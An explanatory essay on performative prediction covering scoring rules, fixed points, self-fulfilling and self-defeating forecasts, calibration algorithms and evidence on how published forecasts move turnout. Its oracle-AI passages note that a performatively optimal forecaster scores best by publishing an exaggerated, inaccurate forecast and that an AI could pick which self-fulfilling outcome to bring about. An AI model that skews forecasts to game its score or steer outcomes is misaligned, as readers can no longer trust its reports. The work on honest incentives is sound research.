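# Performative prediction and self-fulfilling forecasts in AI track records

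## What does it mean for a forecast to change its own outcome?

Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that affect the events they are about. If a newspaper reports a 60% chance that a bank will fail, frightened depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail because of the report. Social scientists argued over such cases for much of the twentieth century, and Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, names Merton, Morgenstern and Simon among those who considered them a central methodological problem. Machine-learning researchers coined the term "performative prediction" in 2020. The subject matters for artificial intelligence because people judge a forecasting system largely by its past accuracy, and an influential system can be accurate either because it foresaw an event or because it helped cause it.

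### Track records and how to score them

A track record is a forecaster's past forecasts together with their outcomes and scores. It lets people evaluate an AI system without understanding how the system works, because they only need to check whether the events happened. AI systems already compete with people in forecasting tournaments, and it seems natural to give a system more say as its record grows. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes how analysts can use scores to decide how much weight each human expert gets in a combined forecast, and how much pay. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider making such scores the objective of an "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that only answers questions and takes no other action. The problem with giving authority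 to the forecaster with the best record is that more people then act on its forecasts, even though it may have earned that record when few people were listening.

The standard score for yes-or-no events comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. The Brier score in its usual modern form is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. (Brier's original formula adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", which doubles every number.)

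Forecasts are well calibrated if events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a modest achievement. Brier gives ten actual rain forecasts, covering three wet occasions and seven dry ones. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because they partly distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

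A proper scoring rule is a scoring formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. Squaring the gap makes the honest report the best one here. If the score were the plain gap, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

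This arithmetic implicitly assumes that the report does not affect the chance of rain, which stayed at 70% while the report moved from 70% to 90%. That assumption is safe enough for rain. John McCarthy stated it in a 1956 paper: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy and adds that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

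### From publication to outcome

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. People who see the forecast revise their expectations and act differently, which makes the event more or less likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention in the causal-inference sense, meaning a change made to the system. One of its examples is the property website Zillow, whose house-price predictions affect sale prices.

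A forecast does not always affect its outcome. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events because nobody else knows of them, from public ones, which can. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts that distinction along with an older, gloomier view. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy, and that this made economic forecasting impossible. But forecasts vary in authority and reach, and readers may ignore a forecast, disbelieve it, or believe it and be unable to act on it. People may also act because of what they expect others to do. For example, a depositor who is sure that her bank is sound still has a reason to join the queue to withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to.

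The response function f describes how a published forecast affects the probability of the event it predicts. If p is the published forecast, f(p) is the true probability of the event once p is public. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is flat. Otherwise, the slope of f is the forecast's influence, meaning how much the true probability changes when the forecast changes.

Suppose the probability of a run on a bank's deposits is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p. The influence is 0.6, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by six. A published forecast of 10% is too low, because publishing it makes the chance of a run 16%. Publishing 16% instead raises the chance to 19.6%. Only a forecast of 25% is accurate once published, since f(0.25) = 0.25. A forecast for which f(p) = p is called a fixed point.

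There can be more than one forecast that would be correct once people react to it. Oesterheld's group give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers' reactions create fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The AI could publish any of the three and be correct, but the choice matters a great deal to the depositors.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

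The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he tells a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing, and a large part of its resources is liquid. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the growing queue makes other depositors more anxious. By the end of the second day, the rumour is true. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by astronomers' predictions of its return.

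In Merton's definition, the prophecy must be false at the start and come true through the behaviour it provokes. For probabilities, a wider definition is more useful: a forecast is self-fulfilling if it is correct at least partly because someone published it. A forecast can be a fixed point without being self-fulfilling. For example, a correct forecast of the comet's return is a fixed point only because f is flat and publication makes no difference. Merton also saw that the bank's failure helps the reputation of whoever predicted it, because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right".

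A self-defeating forecast becomes wrong because it is published. Merton mentions this type only in a footnote, where he calls it a "suicidal prophecy". Traffic is an everyday example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd driving home from a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster, and the country road jams because enough drivers believe the prediction.

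Here the response function slopes downwards. Let p be the published chance that the country road jams, and suppose that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Publish 10%, and so many drivers take the road that the true chance is 82%. Publish 90%, and most of them stay away, which brings it down to 18%. Yet a correct forecast exists, at 50%. So the fact that people react against a forecast does not by itself rule out getting it right. What can rule it out is an abrupt reaction. In a stylised Covid-19 example from Boeken and his co-authors, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Every forecast above one half is then followed by few infections and every other forecast by many, so no number is right. (Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a continuous response function is enough to guarantee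 a fixed point.)

The Covid case also shows that a very useful forecast can score very badly for accuracy. If an agency forecasts an outbreak at 90% and this prompts measures that prevent it, the forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, even though it may have been the agency's best work of the year.

### "Performative", "stable" and "optimal"

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where J. L. Austin used it for utterances that do something instead of describing something. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the machine-learning term to this idea, and note that finance uses it for theoretical models that change the market they describe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote of "Barnesian performativity" in markets. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) describes this as one of several rediscoveries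 or renamings of Merton's concept, along with Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. The usual theory in that field assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect, but the paper lets the source depend on the model. D(m) denotes the outcomes that result when people act on the forecasts of model m, and Risk(r, D(m)) denotes the average loss, such as the Brier score, that model r would have on those outcomes. These definitions lead to two standards for a good forecaster, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

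A forecaster s is performatively stable if no rival beats it on the outcomes which its own forecasts produced:

Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(r, D(s)) for every rival r.

A forecaster o is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when each candidate is judged on the outcomes which its own forecasts would produce:

Risk(o, D(o)) ≤ Risk(r, D(r)) for every rival r.

The formulas differ in a single letter. Stability compares all models on the outcomes that follow from deploying s, whereas optimality judges each model on the outcomes that its own deployment would produce. One can therefore test stability by collecting the outcomes after s is deployed and checking whether any other model would have predicted them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable forecaster to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data it receives contradicts it, even if deploying some other model would have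 led to a lower loss. Optimality is much harder to establish, because the data generally contain nothing about the outcomes that other models would have produced.

A biased coin in the 2020 paper shows the two coming apart. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The forecaster publishes ½ + θX as the probability of heads, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. The stable choice of θ works out as μ/(1 − ε), the optimal one as μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting both μ and ε to 0.2 gives these results when X is +1 (the other case is a mirror image):

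| Forecaster | Published forecast | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that all stable forecasts of this kind are fixed points. The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven points but still has the best score, because its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

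### Forecasts about one person and forecasts about everyone

Most of the machine-learning work concerns forecasts about individuals. In the standard example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. In medicine, a forecast can make the predicted outcome either less or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares a model that predicts hospital readmission with one that predicts death. A high readmission risk can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies cases like these, where predictions about people determine what is done to them and so what happens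 to them.

Forecasts of elections, bank runs and epidemics work differently from predictions about individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in macroeconomics a single central forecast of the whole economy has the causal force, while in machine learning many separate predictions each affect the person they are about. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a navigation system advises drivers one at a time but their combined responses can cause a traffic jam.

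A forecast's influence on its outcome is easier to measure in lending than in elections. A lender with thousands of applicants could offer similar people different rates, or ignore the model's prediction for a random few, and compare how many default. Nobody can do that with a national election. If the forecast on the eve of the vote was 70% and the candidate won, there is no otherwise identical country in which the forecast was 50% or nobody published one. The election yields one outcome, a 0 or a 1, at one value of p, so researchers can't observe the rest of the response function. They can pool many elections to estimate it, but only by assuming that the voters in all of them respond to forecasts in much the same way.

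## Can a published forecast be right when people react to it?

Oskar Morgenstern thought a published forecast could not be right when people react to it. He wrote his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") during a stay at Harvard, and one of his targets was the Harvard Economic Service, which forecast business conditions from a set of statistical series called the ABC curves. According to *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019), he thought the economy too complex to show the regular patterns these forecasters were looking for. He also argued that business forecasting, as then practised, was impossible in itself, an objection he later called "epistemological".

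Of his arguments, the one that has lasted is that the public's reaction to a forecast makes the forecast wrong. Better statistics would not help, because they would improve the forecaster's reputation and so make the public react more.

But this argument has a gap, because a published forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. Suppose an agency forecasts the price of wheat, and farmers plant more when the forecast is high, so that a published forecast of P dollars leads to a price of 12 − 0.5P dollars. A forecast of $10 leads to a glut and a price of $7, while a forecast of $4 leads to a shortage and a price of $10. A forecast of $8 leads to a price of $8, so it is correct even though it influences the farmers as much as the others do.

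### The replies of 1954

This reply appeared in two papers in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). All three researchers proved that a forecast like the $8 one always exists as long as the quantity stays within fixed limits and the response to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

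For a single probability, the proof can be drawn as a graph (this version follows Hardt and Mendler-Dünner). The horizontal axis shows the published forecast p, and the vertical axis shows f(p), the true probability after publication. Both run from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come out correct lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where f(p) = p. The curve of f starts on the left edge at f(0), which can't be negative, so it starts on or above the diagonal. It ends on the right edge at f(1), which can't be more than 1, so it ends on or below the diagonal. If f is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere.

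Let f(p) be the outcome when the forecast p is published. Then f(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) − p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts made of several numbers, such as the chances of five candidates. Vote shares can't respond continuously because votes come in whole numbers, but I don't think this matters much in a large electorate. If the response never jumps by more than a millionth, some forecast will be within about a millionth of being right.

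A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't locate the crossing for the forecaster. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are "those of private predictions", meaning that publication doesn't itself make a correct forecast impossible. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that their forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including the one for how far people will believe the forecast. In the wheat example, suppose that only half the farmers believe the agency and the rest expect last year's price of $10. The price is now 9.5 − 0.25P, and the correct forecast is $7.60. If the agency still publishes $8, the price will be $7.50. The agency can make this error even if it understands the wheat market perfectly, because it has misjudged its own credibility.

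In the model of an economy trading under uncertainty in Jordan (1980), *On the predictability of economic events*, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later maintained only that in most cases of self-defeating forecasts at least one correct forecast exists "conceptually".

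### When there is exactly one correct forecast

A continuous curve can cross the diagonal several times. It can cross only once if the influence of the forecast stays below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by a smaller amount. If 20% and 50% were both correct, moving the forecast from one to the other would move the true probability by the same 30 points, which is an influence of 1.

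This is the one-dimensional case of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also gives a way to find the crossing. The forecaster starts with any forecast, works out the probability that would result from publishing it, publishes that instead, and repeats. For the earlier bank, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p and the only fixed point is 25%. Starting from 10%, the forecasts go to 16%, 19.6%, 21.8% and 23.1%, and the distance to 25% shrinks by two fifths each time. If people react against the forecast, the revisions alternate between too high and too low. For the country road with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, they go from 10% to 82%, 24%, 70% and 34%, getting closer to 50% each time.

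A forecaster who knows f can do all this on paper before publishing. One who doesn't know f needs a supply of similar cases in order to publish, count the outcomes, update and publish again. Machine-learning engineers do something like this whenever they retrain a model on fresh data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the corresponding theorem from the 2020 paper that founded the field. Under this theorem, retraining converges to a single performatively stable model if the data are not too sensitive to the model. The threshold depends on the loss function. For the Brier score and a single published probability, it is an influence of 1, as in Banach's theorem.

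### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give a response function for their newspaper example in which the influence is above 1 in places. If the newspaper's AI publishes p as the chance of a bank run, the true chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so at those three values f(p) = p and the forecast is correct. When p is between 10% and 60%, the product is positive, and readers' reactions make the true chance of a run lower than the published one. Between 60% and 90% the product is negative, so their reactions make the true chance higher.

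Repeated revision therefore leads to different places depending on where it starts:

| Number of revisions | Starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 89.1% |

A forecast that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The slope of f at 60% is 1.225, so a small error there grows by more than a fifth with each revision. The slopes at 10% and 90% are 0.4 and 0.64, so errors near those points shrink. A forecaster that works by revision will therefore almost never settle on 60%, even though 60% is as honest a forecast as the other two.

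Accuracy does not single out one of the three forecasts as best. At a fixed point the event happens with probability p, so the expected Brier score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). That gives 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The 60% forecast scores worst because the outcome is harder to predict. The other two tie, although publishing the 10% forecast probably leaves the bank standing and publishing the 90% forecast probably destroys it.

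Oesterheld's group still treat fixed points as their standard of honesty, with good reason, since a reader could conclude very little from a forecast if the true probability could be far from the published one. But they acknowledge that one might want more than honesty from a powerful oracle AI, which should ideally choose good fixed points over bad ones or not think about influencing the world at all. They suggest that one could try to use such a system only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

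The number of possible correct forecasts depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. In his model, people also revise their expectations after a forecast turns out wrong. With enough hermits, the outcome settles at a stable point, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. With only trackers, expectations are self-fulfilling. A public forecast can then be correct if people fully believe it, even where no correct private forecast was possible, because there was no definite outcome to foresee until somebody published a number.

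### Responses that jump

All of this relies on the curve being continuous, meaning it can be drawn without lifting the pencil. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a case where this fails, a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone could build this box, and no amount of data or computing power would help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction to the box first. The only two possible predictions are both wrong, and there are no values between them for a curve to pass through.

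Even a probability forecast can be impossible to get right if people react only to whether it is above some threshold. In the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose distancing if the forecast is above 50%. The response function is therefore 100% for forecasts up to 50% and 0% for higher ones. It jumps over the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the resulting probability, so there is no fixed point.

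Suppose instead that officials are less rigid, and their chance of imposing distancing rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%. The curve now slopes down instead of dropping, and it crosses the diagonal at 50%, so a correct forecast exists again. But a forecaster that simply keeps correcting itself can fail to reach it, because the influence in that stretch is 5 in size, far above the limit in Banach's theorem. Revising from 49% gives 55%, then 25%, then 100%, then 0%, and after that the forecast alternates between 100% and 0% forever.

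Thresholds of this kind are common. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff. Most earlier results on performative prediction excluded such cases, because they assumed that outcomes change smoothly with the forecast. (Boeken and his co-authors avoid the jump by asking for conditional forecasts, one for each decision that officials might take.)

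### Staying calibrated under any response

Perdomo (2025) proposes a different solution, which is to randomise the forecast. In the distancing example, the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. Officials do nothing after a forecast of 49%, so the wave comes, but after 51% they impose distancing and prevent it. Over many such cases, the forecasts average 50% and waves come half the time.

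His Theorem 3.4 turns this trick into a general method. It defines success by a list of tests, each of which can be thought of as a bettor. A bettor looks at the case and the published forecast p, chooses a stake c between −1 and 1, and receives c × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a bettor who thinks the forecasts are too low in rural districts takes a positive stake there and none elsewhere. The forecaster passes if no bettor on the list wins or loses more than a small amount per case on average. The theorem takes any algorithm that can pass such tests when an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, and converts it into a forecaster that passes them when the public reacts.

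Perdomo's example of such an algorithm is K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. It works as follows:

1. Keep a record of past cases, forecasts and errors, where an error is y − p.
2. When a new case arrives, give every candidate forecast p a running total S(p). This is the sum of the past errors, each weighted by how similar its case and forecast are to the new case and p. (Two situations count as similar if the bettors would take similar stakes in them.) A positive total means that forecasts like this one have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high.
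3. If S(1) is zero or positive, publish 100%. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, publish 0%. If neither holds, search for a p at which S(p) = 0 and publish that.
4. Record the outcome and go back to step 2.
5. After n rounds, stop learning. The n rounds have produced n forecasting rules, one per round. For each new case, pick one of them at random and publish its forecast.

Step 3 uses the pencil argument again, but on a different curve. The public controls f, which may jump, but the forecaster controls S, which is continuous by construction, so a crossing always exists. With this choice of p, no outcome can push the accumulated error further in the direction it already lies. The error moves like a walker who may step only sideways or back relative to the line from the starting point. By Pythagoras, after n steps of length one the walker is at most √n from the start, and dividing by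 n gives an average error of order 1/√n.

How useful this is depends on the list of bettors. If K29 runs on the distancing example with a single bettor who always stakes 1, the first forecast is 100%, so officials impose distancing and no wave comes. The second forecast is 0%, and a wave comes. The forecasts alternate this way forever, each as wrong as possible, even though the average forecast matches the average outcome. If a second bettor is added whose stake equals the published probability, the forecasts swing widely at first, but the ninth to twelfth are 60%, 29%, 61% and 31%, and later ones approach 50% from both sides.

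Even then, the result is weaker than calibration in the usual sense. Someone who sorted the coin-tossing forecaster's record by the exact number published would find a wave after every forecast of 49% and none after any forecast of 51%, so a bettor who could tell the two numbers apart would make a large profit. K29's guarantee covers only stakes that change continuously with the forecast. If a bettor with a steep but continuous stake is on the list, the algorithm eventually moves the two numbers so close together that the stake is nearly the same on both.

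The theorem also needs a lot of data. For a finite list of bettors, Perdomo bounds the average error by

√(k/n) + 4√((log k + log(1/δ))/n),

where k is the number of bettors and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With ten bettors and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 12 percentage points after 10,000 cases and 1.2 points after a million. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much smaller. But the 1/√n rate can't improve without further assumptions, because estimating the bias of an ordinary coin is already that slow.

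The cases must also come from one unchanging source, and people must keep reacting in the same way. That is plausible for a lender with a million similar applicants, but much less so for national elections. If officials noticed that the forecaster only published 49% or 51%, they would presumably stop using 50% as their threshold, and the forecaster would have to start learning again. Each outcome can depend on the forecast for that case, but it must not depend on the forecasts for other cases. This excludes situations where drivers crowd onto one road because they all got the same advice.

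Calibration also doesn't determine which outcome people get when several are possible. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in a repeated game who respond rationally to public predictions from a calibrated algorithm. Over time, their play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria, which are situations where nobody can gain by changing only their own action. For depositors, both joining a bank run and leaving their money in the bank can be equilibria. Perdomo warns that his forecasts can be poor, because a forecaster can pass every continuous test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

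## How strongly do published forecasts move elections, economies and epidemics?

The size of a forecast's influence matters because there is only one correct forecast to publish if influence stays below 1, and there may be several if it is higher. Researchers cannot measure this influence from a single election or recession, so they measure parts of the process that leads from a forecast to an outcome.

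A forecast can have a large effect on beliefs but none on behaviour, or a large effect on behaviour but none on the outcome. Suppose a news site gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning. A supporter who reads this may become more confident that her candidate will win. If she then decides not to vote, the forecast has affected her behaviour as well as her beliefs. But the outcome changes only if enough people like her stay at home and the other side's supporters don't.

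### Beliefs about who will win

Probabilistic election forecasts combine many polls into a candidate's chance of winning, which tends to look much more decisive than the polls behind it. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, calculated that a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote in a typical set of polls has an 87% chance of winning.

They then tested how people read the two numbers. They described an invented US Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel, and chose at random whether each person saw the preferred candidate's expected vote share, her chance of winning, or both. People who saw only the chance of winning were 7 points more certain about the result, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw only the vote share. They also expected a bigger victory. Those who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to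 get 56.5%, while those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%. Among the people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% confused the two numbers and gave almost the same figure for her vote share.

Even so, people did not fully accept the forecast. Those who had read "87%" put the candidate's chance of winning at 69.9% on average, and those who had read the equivalent vote share put it at 59.6%, so the format changed the average answer by about ten points. The main weakness is that the race was hypothetical. In a real campaign, people also have party loyalties, news coverage and friends' opinions to go on.

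Election night in 2018 provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. At about 8:15 p.m., FiveThirtyEight's live forecasting model, which extrapolated poorly from partial vote counts, put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point, apparently because bond traders expected more inflation under a Republican House. The forecast seems to have changed beliefs that people were willing to back with money. But this is one event, and some traders may have misread the same partial counts independently.

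### Turnout

A confident forecast might keep people at home by making their votes seem less likely to decide the result. In a standard model of voting, people vote if P × B + D is greater than C, where P is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is what they gain if their side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing their duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast of an easy win lowers P. But P is tiny in a large election anyway, so the model predicts an effect only if people overestimate P or care about closeness for some other reason.

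Westwood's group tested this with a game. They recruited 1,171 people online, gave each of them $15, and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's projected vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers generated both figures at random, but the two always favoured the same team.

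Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Telling players that they were playing with about 32 people or about 512 also made no difference, so they were probably not calculating P and seem to have roughly judged whether the contest was still open.

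However, this experiment used an online game instead of a real election, and a one-dollar cost is a poor substitute for waiting in line at a polling station.

A French reform provides evidence from real elections. Until 2005, the French territories in the Caribbean, the Americas and Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as mainland France, and the time difference meant that many of their voters could learn the result before voting. In French Polynesia they could know it by 9 a.m. In 2002, many people in these territories had not yet voted when Lionel Jospin, one of the defeated candidates, announced that he was leaving politics. The reform moved their vote to Saturday, so they voted without knowing the mainland result.

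*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these western territories with the eastern ones, which had always voted before the mainland results came out. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east, so the west gained about ten points more. The paper's main estimate is 11 points, and its alternative models, most of which add earlier elections and mainland France, give estimates from 6 to 18. It finds no significant effect in parliamentary elections, where the mainland results don't settle who wins the local seat. This makes it less likely that turnout rose in the west for some unrelated reason.

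The study covers only five territories, with about 1.5% of French voters. The estimates broadcast at 8 p.m. on the mainland also gave voters much more certainty than an ordinary forecast would. They were usually within 0.3 percentage points of the official result, so voters in the west knew who had won. The 11-point figure is therefore best read as an estimate of the effect of removing nearly all uncertainty.

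Leaked exit polls seem to have a smaller effect. Belgian and Swiss media, which are not bound by the French ban on publishing exit polls early, published them with unusual confidence during the second round of the 2017 presidential election. According to *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, turnout then fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The estimate compares turnout at different hours with the first round and with earlier elections, so it relies on voters otherwise voting at similar times.

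Ordinary polls leave much more uncertainty than exit polls. The best evidence about them comes from *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023), a study of 52 national referendum votes in Switzerland. The canton of Geneva records how many postal ballots arrive each day, and about 90% of its voters vote by post. The last national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote, when many people have their ballot papers at home. The study uses Geneva's records to compare turnout just before and just after each poll.

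They found that a poll closer by one standard deviation (a typical difference between polls) raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days, or a little over one point in total. Turnout stayed higher until election day, so people were not just posting the same ballots sooner. Turnout did not differ before the poll came out. Campaigns did advertise more in newspapers after close polls, but only three days later, when turnout had already risen. In the rest of the country, close polls raised turnout more where local newspapers covered them more.

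The design is strong, except that the daily records come from a single canton. The finding also complicates the result of the online game, where vote shares had no effect. Swiss voters responded to polls of support for each side, even though nobody had converted the polls into a chance of winning.

### Experiments that found no effect

Several field experiments, however, found that polls had little or no effect on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave voters polls that indicated either a close race or a less close one. These forecast-like messages changed voters' beliefs but apparently not their turnout. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for US state governors also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted.

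One explanation, from Bursztyn and colleagues, is that people who weren't sent a poll could still read about the race in newspapers. Both groups may therefore have had the same beliefs about the race by election day, and the experiment would then find no effect even if closeness mattered a lot. Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of their evidence depends on how far their messages changed beliefs.

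The wording and delivery of the messages may also matter. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report a positive effect in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They argue that some earlier experiments did not separate the effect of closeness from the effect of how the message encouraged people to vote. Westwood's group mention an earlier trial in which news of a close race raised turnout among people reached by telephone, while postcards had no effect. Perhaps few people read the postcards.

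On balance, the evidence suggests that polls do affect turnout, but only slightly. The Swiss design avoids information leaks because the whole country received the news at once. An effect of about one percentage point would be easy to miss in an experiment whose two groups ended up with nearly the same beliefs.

### From turnout to the result

A fall in turnout affects the result only if it is larger on one side. In the online game, Westwood's group found no evidence that likely winners and likely losers reacted differently, but they suspect that the two sides react less alike in real elections. In the survey experiment, seeing a probability increased people's certainty most when their preferred candidate was ahead.

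A forecast's effect on the result depends heavily on the difference between the two sides' reactions. In a hypothetical race, both candidates have the same number of supporters, and 60% of each side would vote if nobody published a forecast, producing a tie. A website then gives one candidate a 90% chance of winning, and her supporters' turnout falls by the 6.9 points from the online game. The table shows what happens under three possible reactions among her opponent's supporters, assuming that chance events add an error to her margin with a standard deviation of five points.

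| Fall in turnout among her opponent's supporters | Her expected margin | Her true chance of winning | Average influence of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 points | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 5.9 points | −0.9 points | 43% | −0.2 |
| None | −6.1 points | 11% | −1.0 |

The last column divides the change in her true chance by the 40-point change in the forecast, from 50% to 90%. The same measured effect on her supporters' behaviour could have no influence on the outcome or turn a 90% favourite into a clear underdog. A real race would probably be much nearer the top of the table than the bottom, since it would be strange if only one side reacted. But the middle row requires only a one-percentage-point gap between the two sides, and no turnout experiment so far could confidently rule that out.

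The Swiss study has evidence of such a gap. It had no data on how individuals voted, so it identified the municipalities that supported the parties on the trailing side. After closer polls, turnout rose more in those municipalities and the trailing side got a higher share of the vote there, which is an underdog effect.

Bursztyn and colleagues then simulated the referendum results under different polls, for example if each poll had shown an average degree of closeness. Several referendums, including votes on immigration, pensions and corporate taxes, could have gone the other way. They describe these scenarios as plausible, which seems the right level of confidence. The simulations assume that the average effect applies to each vote, and many of the votes were close enough for a small error to change the simulated result.

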